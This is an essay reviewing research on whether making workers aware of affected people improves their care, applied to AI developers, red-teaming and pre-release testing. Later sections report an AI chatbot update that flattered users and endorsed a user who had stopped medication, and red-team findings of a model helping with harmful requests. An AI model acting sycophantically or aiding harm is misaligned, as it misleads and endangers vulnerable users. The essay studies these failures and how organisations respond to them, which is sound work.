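A later pair of experiments directly measured a safety behavior, hand washing. Health workers often wash their hands less than half as many times as they should. In *It's Not All About Me*, Grant and Hofmann (2011) suspected that they do it mainly to protect patients, though some researchers had assumed that they do it mainly to protect themselves. Doctors and nurses are around infections all day and seldom catch one, so they may feel invulnerable even though they know their patients are at risk.

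Grant and Hofmann put one of three signs above each of 66 soap and gel dispensers in an American hospital. The first read "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases." The second replaced "you" with "patients", and the third had the hospital managers' slogan, "Gel in, wash out." Cleaning staff who did not know the purpose of the experiment weighed the bags of soap and gel. At the dispensers with the patient sign, hospital staff used 37% of the contents in the two weeks before the signs went up and 54% in the two weeks after. Use barely changed at the other dispensers.

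Nine months later, the researchers put the patient sign in four units of the same hospital and the personal sign in four similar ones. Observers with nursing qualifications secretly recorded whether staff cleaned their hands before and after touching a patient. Compliance rose from 81% to 89% in the units with the patient sign and stayed at 80% in the others.

The second experiment gives weaker support to the patient sign than these averages suggest. Physicians' compliance rose by about 20 percentage points with the patient sign, but also by about 15 points with the personal sign. In the units with the personal sign, compliance among technicians, social workers and other support staff fell from 85% to 68%, which offset the physicians' improvement. These subgroups were small, so chance could explain much of the variation. Both experiments ended after two weeks, and Grant and Hofmann warned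 that the effect might fade as staff got used to the signs. They did not count infections, but estimated from earlier research that the signs had prevented two to nine in each experiment.

The signs mentioned patients as a group and identified no individual. If they worked, they did so by reminding staff of statistical victims when staff could protect them. Grant and Hofmann wondered whether a sign about "the patient in this room" would work better, but did not test one. The result fits the finding from the charity experiments that people act more generously when they automatically see the consequences of a choice, whether or not they can identify the person affected.

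However, hand washing is unusually easy to prompt, because a nurse who reads the sign knows exactly what to do and can do it in a few seconds. An engineer who reads that testing protects users may not know which test is missing.

### Photographs beside CT scans

Radiologists often make decisions about people from files without meeting them, so their work is somewhat like that of AI developers. Yehonatan Turner, a trainee radiologist in Jerusalem, noticed that he approached ultrasound examinations differently from CT scans because he could see the patient during an ultrasound. For *The Effects of Including a Patient's Photograph to the Radiographic Examination*, Turner and Hadas-Halpern (2008) photographed consenting patients and had the photograph appear whenever a radiologist opened the patient's file. All 15 radiologists in the study said that they felt more empathy for the patients and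 that they read the scans more carefully.

The most famous result concerned incidental findings, which are abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan. According to *Patient Photos Spur Radiologist Empathy and Eye for Detail* (2008), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the radiologists reread 81 scans with such findings three months later, without the photographs, and failed to report about 80% of the findings they had reported the first time. Turner and Hadas-Halpern's abstract gives the same percentage but mentions only 30 reread scans.

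The 80% figure is misleading because of how the researchers chose the scans. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Is better care a JPG away?*, the 81 scans were those, out of 318, in which radiologists had found something the first time. Suppose that 160 scans each contain one minor abnormality, and that a radiologist reports it half the time, with or without a photograph. The first reading will produce about 80 findings. If he then rereads only those 80 scans, he will report about 40 abnormalities. Findings will seem to have fallen by 50%, although the photograph made no difference. Rereading the other 80 scans would produce about 40 more findings and cancel out the fall, but the researchers don't include those scans. If radiologists reported such abnormalities only one time in five, selection alone would produce a drop of 80%.

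Turner also made a fairer comparison, described in AuntMinnie's *Pictures add a lot of words to radiologists' reports* (2008). He randomly assigned 96 scans to three groups. Radiologists read 32 scans with a photograph and then, three months later, without it. They read 38 in the opposite order, and 26 without a photograph both times. They reported an average of 4.01 incidental findings with a photograph and 2.74 without, or about a third fewer. Their reports were longer with the photograph whether it came first or second, so they weren't simply losing interest by the second reading.

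*Patient photos personalize imaging exams, affect radiologists' approach to reading* (Ma, 2008) reports no consistent pattern in the control group, which had no photographs at either reading. This suggests that the passage of three months doesn't explain the difference in the other two groups. But this result doesn't support the 80% figure, because Turner hadn't chosen the control scans for having findings at the first reading. To check that figure, researchers would need to take scans in which radiologists had found something without a photograph, and count how many of those findings radiologists didn't report at a second reading, also without a photograph.

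Even the smaller difference may not last or help patients. Experts interviewed for the Daily Herald's *Should the radiologist see your face, too?* suspected that the photographs worked partly because they were new, in which case the effect would fade once every file had one. A radiologist writing in Diagnostic Imaging pointed out that many incidental findings are harmless cysts or benign growths, and that confirming this can require more scans, more radiation and sometimes a biopsy. An AI lab could similarly overestimate the benefit of showing reviewers users' stories if it counted the problems they flagged without checking how many were real.

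A much larger study by Harvard researchers, *Patient Photograph Association With Radiologist Recommendations for Additional Imaging* (2024), examined 60,543 reports on head and neck scans from a hospital system that had photographs in some patients' records. The odds that a radiologist recommended another scan were 15% lower when the record displayed a photograph. If radiologists would otherwise recommend one in 7.5% of reports, that figure would fall to about 6.4%. In Turner's study, by contrast, radiologists made more recommendations when they saw a photograph, but he counted recommendations for treatment as well as imaging.

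Radiology Business' *Does placing a patient's photograph in the EHR influence radiologist behavior?* describes the Harvard study as an experiment, but the researchers only analyzed existing records. Patients with a photograph on file may differ from other patients in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. The researchers also couldn't say whether fewer recommendations were good for patients, since fewer scans could mean fewer needless tests or a missed tumor. Photographs may well change what radiologists do, but the direction of the change seems to depend on the setting, and these studies haven't shown that patients end up healthier.

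A patient's photograph also takes some of a radiologist's attention away from the X-ray. *Impact of Patient Photographs on Radiologists' Visual Search of Chest Radiographs* tracked the eyes of ten radiologists as they checked the position of lines and tubes in 21 chest X-rays. With a photograph beside the X-ray, they looked at the X-ray for about 26 seconds instead of 31 and at the photograph for about four, so the total hardly changed. The eye tracking doesn't show whether they missed anything as a result, but three of the ten said the photographs distracted them. A safety reviewer with a fixed amount of time might likewise spend some of it reading a user's life story and have less left for the model's replies.

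When asked what the photographs should show, nine of these radiologists wanted the neck and eight the chest, but only five wanted the face. This suggests they valued the photographs more as information than as a reminder of the person. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* (Tridandapani, Bhatti and colleagues, 2019) describes several benefits of this kind. In one earlier experiment, radiologists caught 77% of simulated mix-ups between patients when they had photographs, compared with 31% without them. In one case, a photograph of a diabetic man's foot showed an ulcer on the third toe, so the radiologist knew where to look for infected bone. Three of the paper's authors list a company, Camerad Technologies, among their affiliations, but the benefit is easy to understand and does not depend on empathy. Similarly, a harmed user's conversation may help an engineer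 mainly because it contains the exact reply that went wrong.

A photograph can also mislead. The Daily Herald article describes a black girl whose cough and fever had puzzled her doctors for years. When she was eight, a radiologist looked at her chest X-ray and recognized cystic fibrosis, a disease that doctors tend to associate with white children. The radiologist had never met her, which may be why he or she noticed it. The Harvard researchers found no clear sign that the effect of photographs depended on a patient's race, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference.

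### People helped and people harmed

The scholarship student told the callers that their work had improved his life, whereas a harmed user or her parents would tell developers that their product had contributed to the harm. Both meetings would show workers that their work affects people, and this awareness helped explain why students worked longer in the experiments with Eric. But the lifeguards also seem to have responded to feeling valued by others. Meeting a bereaved family might make a developer feel less valued, which could offset the motivation from seeing their effect on people.

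Grant and colleagues did not test hostile contact, but they cite extensive research on the harm it can do. Doctors and nurses who deal with antagonistic patients, teachers with hostile students, and service staff with aggressive customers often become stressed, exhausted and less motivated. Meeting a family whose child has died could also be distressing for everyone, even if the family is courteous.

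Guilt could make a developer work harder to fix the model, especially if she knows what went wrong and has the authority to change it. It could also make her avoid the subject or decide that the user was to blame. Grant and Wade-Benzoni (2009) argue that when events at work make employees aware of death, their behavior can change substantially, but in different ways. Some, they argue, become anxious and protect themselves, while others reflect on their lives and want to do more for other people. Their article is theoretical and concerns death in general, not deaths that employees may have helped to cause. Still, it gives a reason to expect that an account of a user's suicide would affect members of the same team differently.

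The hand-washing experiment comes closest to the position of a lab before a release. Hospital staff who read the patient sign were thinking about people they might infect, not people they had already infected, so they could still prevent the harm and were not being accused of anything. A lab might get a similar benefit by telling developers about the users a model could put at risk while there is still time to change it. This would probably make developers less defensive than meeting someone the previous model had harmed, although it might also be less memorable.

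Workers in these experiments also rarely had to choose between the people they affected and their employer. Callers received extra pay for raising more money, and their manager wanted them to stay on the phone. The hospital wanted its staff to wash their hands. An engineer who responds to a user's story by asking for a later launch may go against her manager's wishes and her own financial interest. The experiments therefore offer some evidence about attention and effort, and the radiology studies offer a little about individual decisions, but none tested whether contact leads workers to oppose a superior's decision or change an organization's rules.

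Extra effort may also be less useful in a lab than in a call center. A caller who wants to do more can dial another number, but an engineer has to work out which change to the model would have prevented the harm. Grant and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to planning or task strategies, which are a large part of safety research.

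## Testing harm stories on AI practitioners

A few researchers have tested how stories of harm affect people who build AI systems. In the most relevant experiment, developers who read vivid stories about their own product hurting someone spent about three times as long looking for possible harms as they had without a story. They also thought of kinds of harm they had missed. But the experiment was small, the victims were fictional, and nobody measured whether any product became safer.

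### What developers count as harm

A story is most useful to a developer who has overlooked the harm it describes, and interviews suggest that developers overlook many harms. For *Implementing Ethics in AI*, Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) interviewed eight people working on three health-care projects in Finland. These developers considered only physical harm relevant and believed their systems couldn't cause any. A data analyst admitted that a tool for detecting social marginalization might distort how a region spends its money, but added that "no one is going to die because of it". The developers worried about bugs and leaked data, and had ways to prevent both. They could also imagine their systems hurting people in other ways, but had no method for dealing with those harms.

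The same group interviewed six people at five companies for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019). All six said that ethics was useful to their organization but that their development practices did not take it into account. One of them, who led the development of medical software, said that strict regulations already settled most ethical questions, so the team thought about them even less.

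Both studies are small and predate ChatGPT. The idea of harm has widened since then, at least at the largest labs. OpenAI now includes emotional reliance on a chatbot in its standard safety tests, which a developer who counted only physical harm would not have looked for.

More recent fieldwork suggests that having a method isn't enough either. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 22 hours of observation and interviews that Carnegie Mellon researchers conducted in 2023 at a technology organization. The organization wanted to introduce responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, safety and other ethical risks. A governance team had written templates and training materials and coached data scientists in using them, but the data scientists mostly ignored the templates. One skipped the sections on fairness, and another team filled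 in its forms after the work was over, to satisfy clients. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none.

The researchers suspected that news coverage was partly to blame. The data scientists had heard so much about racist and sexist algorithms that they may have assumed a project involving neither race nor gender was safe. This is a guess based on a single organization, but if it is right, showing developers more of the same news will not help.

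### How the researchers made the stories

Nahar and colleagues wanted to reach people who were not already advocates of responsible AI. They wrote what they called "sticky stories", using ideas from *Made to Stick*, a popular book on what makes messages memorable. Each story describes harm from the reader's own system, so that it is relevant to the reader's work. Each should also be concrete, severe and surprising, and the set should cover a variety of victims and harms.

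In the main example, David is the only employee who uses his building's accessibility elevator. His company installs an AI system to schedule maintenance. The system learns that hardly anyone rides David's elevator, so it delays repairs to it in favor of busier ones, and his complaints have no effect. During the annual shareholder meeting, the elevator breaks down and traps him for hours. David's account spreads online, and investigators discover that the same system has neglected accessibility elevators in dozens of buildings. The company faces millions of dollars in fines, settlements and repairs.

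An engineer who writes maintenance software might never have thought of it as a fairness problem, but the story's ending gives her two reasons to care, the bill and the harm to David. In the later trial, a sticky story reminded one participant of a biased model that had cost a company millions of dollars. A strong reaction to such a story may therefore have little to do with sympathy for the victim.

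OpenAI's language model GPT-4o writes the stories from a developer's description of a system and its purpose. It first lists the people the system might affect, including some whom developers tend to forget. A program that recommends films obviously affects viewers, for example, but a producer could also lose income if it never suggests her films. GPT-4o then writes a story for each combination of a group and a type of harm, such as unequal access to opportunities, and rewrites the stories to make them less predictable. Software sorts them into ten clusters and picks from the five smallest, which are likely to contain the most unusual stories. Finally, GPT-4o adds detail, makes the consequences more serious and chooses the two most severe stories.

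For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write plain stories of about the same length from a single instruction, then graded 120 stories of each type. All the sticky stories counted as concrete, compared with 2% of the plain ones, and 78% counted as surprising, compared with 35%. Slightly fewer sticky stories counted as relevant (89% against 98%), because some were too dramatic for readers to relate to. GPT-4o also did most of the grading, but a researcher who independently rated 30 stories largely agreed with it, except about which ones were severe.

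### The trial

Nahar and colleagues advertised their study as being about how people evaluate machine learning systems in general, because advocates of responsible AI are the most likely to volunteer for a study on that topic. They got 291 responses and usable results from 29 practitioners, each of whom received a $35 gift card for a session of about an hour.

Each participant assessed a project of their own, using two sections of Microsoft's published form for such assessments. One section is about whether the system might distribute resources or opportunities unfairly, and the other is about whether it might stereotype, demean or ignore some groups. Participants listed who could suffer and how, thinking aloud while a researcher listened. Everyone completed the first section without a story. For the second, the researchers randomly gave each person either two plain stories or two sticky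 ones. Judging from the published averages, 13 people read plain stories and 16 read sticky ones.

| Stories in the second task | Average minutes, first task and second | Average harms listed, first task and second | New kinds of harm in the second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.5, then 8.3 | 1.46, then 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Sticky | 5.4, then 16.6 | 1.31, then 2.31 | 1.38 |

The 16 people who read sticky stories came up with 22 new kinds of harm between them, while the 13 who read plain stories came up with four. One developer of code-generation tools, who did not believe in responsible AI, had spent two minutes on the first task and listed nothing. After reading the sticky stories, the developer called one of them very implausible, but then conceded that the system might favor code written by English speakers.

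Everyone did the task without a story first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the second task. But the people who read plain stories did the tasks in the same order and hardly changed, so the order doesn't explain the gap between the two groups. It mainly weakens the comparison between having a story and having none. The sticky group also happened to be faster on the first task and to name fewer kinds of harm, which left them more room to name new ones on the second. The differences between the groups remained large after the researchers adjusted for first-task performance and experience.

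The measured time included reading, but two 175-word stories take only about two minutes to read, and the plain ones were just as long. People with plain stories tended to skim, while those with sticky ones took longer because they stopped to ask whether such a thing could happen in their own project. They could also request more stories, and one participant spent 31 minutes on five. Some of this time may reflect confusion rather than interest, and participants identified only one more harm per person in the 11 extra minutes.

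The count of new kinds of harm is also weaker evidence than it appears. The program deliberately spreads its stories across different types of harm, so a participant could score a new kind by restating a story rather than thinking of a harm themselves. The plain group was the only one in which the researchers noticed people trying to copy stories, but they could not always have told a paraphrase from an original idea.

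A bigger limitation is that the victims were fictional, so David is not an identified victim despite his name and story. The trial therefore tested vividness but didn't isolate it, because the sticky stories were also more surprising, more severe and more varied than the plain ones. If surprise caused most of the effect, an unexpected failure with no person in it might have held people's attention just as well. A version of the elevator story that mentioned only "wheelchair users" would have helped to separate these explanations. Still, the practitioners responded to text alone, whereas Grant's callers improved after meeting a student but not after only reading his letter.

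Five of the 29 participants were already advocates, which is too few to show that advocates don't benefit from stories. Nahar and colleagues report that stories made little difference to these five, but two of them were among the eight participants who added several new kinds of harm after reading sticky stories, and one of those two had left the first section blank. If stories do make little difference to advocates, a lab should show stories to its product engineers before its safety team.

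Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 of the participants to ask whether they had changed anything. Nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described specific changes, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, checking training data more strictly and, in one case, revising the team's terms and conditions. Of the three who had read plain stories, one had a vague intention, one had done nothing, and one had plans and had told colleagues about the study. People who had changed something had more reason to reply, and nobody checked their accounts.

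The trial is therefore good evidence that vivid stories raise attention. It is weaker evidence that they raise effort, since the participants worked for only a few more minutes, in a paid session with a researcher present. The evidence about decisions comes from a handful of self-reports, and the evidence about standing rules comes from one team's terms and conditions, which may not have changed the product.

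A relevant story may also be harder to write for lab staff. The participants' projects had a definite purpose, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. An engineer who trains such a model could read about David and decide the elevator company should have been more careful.

### Real incidents or invented ones

Other researchers have built tools that help developers anticipate harm. Some display reports of real incidents, while others use a language model to invent examples. AHA!, an early tool of the second type, generates short scenarios about the different people a system might affect, and the plain stories in the trial imitated this approach. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports that AHA!'s developers evaluated it by interviewing responsible-AI researchers, who needed less persuading than most engineers.

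Farsight, which Wang and colleagues built at Google, does both. It works inside the software where people write prompts, the instructions that turn a general model into a product. If someone writes a prompt for a therapy chatbot, Farsight shows news about similar products from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harms and near misses. It also uses a language model to suggest how people might use the chatbot, whom it could affect and how it might hurt them.

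Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 Google employees. Participants first listed possible harms from an email summarizer without help. They then examined a program for detecting toxic text, using either Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide based on existing resources. Finally, they listed possible harms from an article summarizer, again without help. Compared with their first lists, those who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms, those who had used the simpler version listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer.

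This is a better test of learning than the sticky-stories trial, because participants had no examples in front of them and were assessing a different product. But they did the final task right after using the tool, so we don't know whether the effect lasts. Seven reviewers also judged the harms participants listed to be no more likely or severe, on average, than the ones from before they used the tool. However, the reviewers barely agreed with one another, so they could easily have missed a real improvement.

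Participants rated the panel of real incidents lower than Farsight's other features. Some found the reports irrelevant to their product, and others did not want to stop and read news articles. In an earlier design study, ten Google employees rated the helpfulness of ideas for the tool on a five-point scale. They gave the latest AI incidents 2.4, related incidents 3.3, and AI-generated examples of how people might use the product 4.1. These developers seem to have cared more about whether a problem concerned their own product than about whether it had really happened. If so, circulating news about another company's chatbot would probably have little effect on a lab's developers.

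Farsight also made some people uncomfortable because it showed them problems without solutions. One participant said that people have an "empathy quota", and that making them aware of harms they can't address might displace more useful work. Another felt anxious about possible misuses and unable to do much to stop them. Wang and colleagues later added links to safety resources but did not test whether these helped.

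Real incidents may be more useful once someone has selected and summarized them. Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) tested BLIP, a tool that uses a language model to summarize news reports about a technology's unwanted effects and sort them by the area of life they concern. Nine computer scientists listed an average of 6.11 such effects from memory, then 3.88 more by searching the internet, and then 7.00 more with BLIP. The last figure is high given that they had already run out of ideas twice, although effects copied from the screen also counted. One participant, who had written several papers on social media and mental health, kept to health risks while searching online but moved on to privacy, the economy and free speech after using BLIP. The researchers checked 50 of the tool's summaries and judged eight inaccurate.

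Knowing about more harms did not always make people feel responsible for them. In a second study, six doctoral students used BLIP to find reports relevant to their own projects. Three still saw dealing with unwanted effects as tangential to their technical work. One, who worked on robots, felt unqualified to address harms that were mostly social and economic. Staff at a large lab could more easily feel that such problems are not their responsibility, since their employer has whole teams for them.

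*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a newer tool designed to find more relevant incidents. It compares a new product with 2,034 past incidents, using features such as the product's purpose, users and type of output. In 86% of comparisons, a language model rated the tool's selections above those from a more generic method. The researchers had also trained the tool on a language model's relevance ratings, so this result may partly reflect how language models judge relevance, although they checked a sample of the comparisons against human judgments. In a separate study, 21 people familiar with AI considered a broader range of risks when they used RiskLens. They also pointed out that the tool didn't account for details such as a product's existing safeguards and the vulnerable groups it affects.

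Invented examples also have limits, especially in specialized fields. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops in which 54 people worked in teams to assess the possible effects of a chatbot companion and a system for allocating donated kidneys. AI assistance improved the teams' assessments of the chatbot but made little difference for the kidney system, which requires more expert knowledge to assess. Some teams also used empathy mapping, in which people write down what a particular user sees, hears, thinks and feels. But the main results concern the AI assistance, so they don't show whether imagining a person improved the assessments. The results suggest that generated stories will help a lab more with everyday uses of a chatbot than with, say, its use in a hospital.

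### Surprises that come from users

Nahar and colleagues set out to surprise developers, but the effect of a surprise seems to depend on what it is about. In *Bright and Dark Imagining*, Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues analyzed 69 interviews from 2018 and 2019, mostly with engineers and scientists who were creating AI systems. Technical surprises were common and usually pleasant. One man was amazed when his simple chess program made a move he hadn't thought it capable of. Such moments encouraged people to see AI as almost magical and to dwell on its benefits. These people left the dangers to regulators and ethicists, or relied on general rules such as avoiding military work.

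Surprises involving users or people from other fields were rarer and tended to have the opposite effect. Josh, who was developing a health-care robot, saw fear in users' eyes during his first test with them. He had been concentrating on accuracy and performance, but now made user-friendliness his priority. An intern found that an image classifier was miscounting pedestrians and cyclists, and began to worry that it would miss a child on a scooter or someone in a wheelchair. People with experiences like these more often felt personally responsible and built limits into their products. One researcher had a game-design program wait for human artists to send in their work, so that the program could never replace them.

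Josh's test comes closer to meeting an affected person than anything in the sticky-stories trial. The users were real, and he could still change the robot before it hurt anyone. The test appears to have influenced product decisions as well as his attention.

However, the interviewees were describing their own pasts, and people who already worried about harm may have been more likely to seek out users. Hagtvedt and colleagues also did not examine whether the developers who felt responsible made safer products than those who left safety to others. About half of the interviewees mainly imagined benefits and about 30% mainly imagined harms, but most imagined some of both.

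Interviewees also tended to dismiss predictions of an AI apocalypse as unrealistic. When a system failed at a simple task, they took the failure as a sign that the system was harmless. A lab that wants its engineers to take a harm seriously may therefore do better to describe a plausible problem that a real user has had with the engineers' own product than to tell the most dramatic story it can find.

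## Using and attacking a model before release

Josh, who was developing the health-care robot, saw frightened users while he could still change it. AI labs have a similar chance before each launch, when staff and hired testers talk to the new model. Some use it as a customer would, and others red-team it, deliberately trying to make it produce harm in order to find its weaknesses. In the best-documented cases, testers of both kinds noticed serious problems early, but the people who could act on their warnings often trusted other evidence more or knew little about what the testers had seen.

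### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Software companies call it dogfooding when employees use their own product in daily work. OpenAI also runs a more deliberate check, which it informally calls a vibe check. Before a launch, experienced staff talk to the new model at length and judge whether its replies feel helpful and respectful, partly to catch problems that automated tests miss. In April 2025, staff found a problem during a vibe check, but OpenAI launched the model anyway.

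OpenAI gave its version of events a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

While updating GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions, each trained slightly differently. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like replies that agree with them, so this probably encouraged sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their welfare. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened another training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

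OpenAI first narrowed the candidates to the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned malicious users. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own guidelines for its models included avoiding it and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to small groups of users and comparing the results. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily.

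Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH a vibe check. A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI said the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about changes in tone and style. But three employees said the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the testers' formal feedback. A manager can more easily overrule a vague feeling that something is off than a warning that the model is doing something the company's guidelines forbid.

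OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25, and users immediately complained about the flattery. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it "has potential." Other replies were more dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

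On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Public complaints had led to this reversal within three days, after the vibe check had not prevented the release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time that the restored version, from late March, also flattered users too much. The company kept it because an older version would have been worse at math, science and coding. So a vibe check had not stopped the March version either, although we can't tell from either account whether the testers had objected to it.

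Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests why managers trusted the A/B test over their own experts. AI researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, and hundreds of measurements probably favored the new model. New models also often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, so testers can doubt their own impressions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries emphasize commercial pressure more, because the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success. Lambert disagrees, reporting that the people who train models' behavior at leading labs aren't thinking about user retention. Both views could be right, because those people don't necessarily choose which version to launch.

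An A/B test was also very unlikely to detect the most serious harm. Suppose OpenAI had tried HH on 100,000 people. At the 0.07% rate it later estimated, about 70 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If HH had doubled that number, the additional 70 people would have had almost no effect on an average over 100,000 users, and some of them might have given the model a thumbs-up.

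The decision may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't published how often vibe checks raised concerns about updates that turned out to be harmless. If testers felt uneasy about half of all updates, managers could have learned very little from their unease about HH.

In its post-mortem, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to change its rules so that problems with a model's behavior could stop a release. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good. This change would be significant because it would give weight to what testers notice but cannot yet measure.

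It is hard to tell whether the rule has made any difference. OpenAI announced it was adding tests for sycophancy, and later added emotional reliance to its standard tests. But these are new measurements, and the harder part of the promise was to act on testers' impressions without one. In July 2025 Georgetown Law concluded that outsiders could not verify whether OpenAI had made the changes it described. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced blocking any launch since then because of testers' impressions, although companies seldom publicize products they decide not to release.

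The commercial pressure continued. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less likely to validate whatever users said. According to four employees, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff two months later that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### What staff cannot learn from their own use

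Anyone can notice flattery, but many other harms depend on who the user is. Lab employees are adults, and few are isolated or in the middle of a mental health crisis. If ChatGPT calls an engineer a genius, she will probably be amused or annoyed, but a man who has hardly slept for three days and has nobody else to talk to may believe it. The engineer can't learn how the same reply would affect him just by using the model herself.

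Lambert notes that many people at leading labs work with carefully written prompts or special versions of a model, so their experience differs from the average user's. Their tests may also be too short. After the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. A tester who starts a new conversation for each question would miss this.

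Testers' own reactions can still be a useful clue. In 2024, outside testers of a new voice feature thanked ChatGPT more often than usual, and at the end some told it "I'll miss you." The feature led OpenAI to run its first study of how ChatGPT affects users' emotions, with researchers at MIT. They analyzed survey answers from over 4,000 users and had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use was the cause, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more, but it suggests that staff should look for harm in people whose habits are very different from their own.

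In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a talk to colleagues about protecting vulnerable users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, employees told him afterward how much the work mattered, and some described what family members or friends had been through and offered to help. For them, statistics about vulnerable users may have brought a particular person to mind. The talk seems to have drawn more attention to the work and perhaps more effort, though we don't know how many of the offers led to anything.

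A lab can also recruit testers who have more in common with the people at risk. One of GPT-4's testers, who is queer, told the Financial Times (2023) about trying hard to get the model to recommend conversion therapy and finding that it pushed back. But no lab could ethically test an unproven model on a suicidal teenager.

A Chinese company developing a therapy chatbot tested it on real users and watched over them. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed an engineer on the project for *Organization Matters*. When a user in the tests showed signs of distress, staff offered to meet them in person and arranged for a counselor to follow up. The engineer saw this as a duty because the users were helping the company. The team also found that standard psychological questionnaires confused or irritated people when a chatbot presented them. The psychologists advising the team had not expected this, and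 the team shortened the questionnaires. This is only one engineer's account, but contact with real people seems to have led the team both to help them and to change the product.

### What red-teamers find and who hears about it

A tester can partly overcome the limits of dogfooding by asking what a vulnerable person might ask. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, did this in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Other companies could already build products on OpenAI's language model, and one such product was Replika, an app that let people create AI friends. Some users wrote online that they needed these companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. Krueger asked the model about eating disorders and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

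Her findings added to a debate among OpenAI's staff. Krueger and some others thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while their opponents argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for "adult content." The ban covered sexual conversations, which were common on Replika, but not the replies that had alarmed Krueger.

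By 2025 OpenAI was routinely testing new models with questions about suicide and health, much as Krueger had done. But that spring it was still not searching users' conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Her tests show that a tester can find a danger without meeting anyone it has harmed. They seem to have influenced the rules less than the argument about sexual content did.

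In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, the entrepreneur Nathan Labenz describes testing GPT-4 and trying to warn OpenAI's board. His company, an OpenAI customer, received early access to the model in August 2022, about seven months before the public. He joined the red team and, by his own account, tested the model 80 hours a week for two months. The first version he used would try to help with any request, however harmful. A later version was supposed to refuse dangerous requests but failed a very basic test. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, he called the experience "scary, strange, and confusing."

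Labenz supported the release of GPT-4 but warned OpenAI that the next generation might be too dangerous without better safeguards. When he asked what conditions the model had to meet before release, staff would not tell him. He then spoke to a member of the board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. OpenAI found out and removed him from the red team for talking to outsiders. Staff told the board member that Labenz could not be trusted, and she decided to pursue the matter internally.

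This is only Labenz's account, and a company has good reasons to stop testers from discussing an unreleased product. His warnings may also have had more effect than he knew. OpenAI released ChatGPT with a weaker model first, and he found its safeguards far more effective than those he had tested. Still, it is striking that a board member with the power to question a release had not spent even an hour with the model. In that time, she could have seen for herself what Labenz was worried about.

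Most red-teamers have even less access to decision-makers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes a workforce of employees, outside experts, volunteers and contract workers, many of them overseas. For an early project, Anthropic hired several hundred crowdworkers without special training. Employees usually have more secure jobs than contractors but may be unable to refuse the work. Confidentiality agreements can prevent both groups from speaking publicly.

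Managers mostly rely on written reports to learn what testers found. A report might record that a model gave dangerous advice in 12 of 400 attempts, which is useful for tracking progress but leaves out what it was like to read the advice. Gillespie and colleagues add that it is unclear how many of the problems red-teamers find are fixed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red-teaming is "merely performative" unless an organization tracks these problems and checks the fixes.

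Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or related work, and their accounts suggest why some organizations don't want to hear about problems. Most said that testing began only after engineers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes began just before the public release. By then, a serious finding could require expensive changes and delay the release. One tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team, which defends the system, win. In another project, testers found a flaw that the defenders could not repair, and managers ordered the testers to stop.

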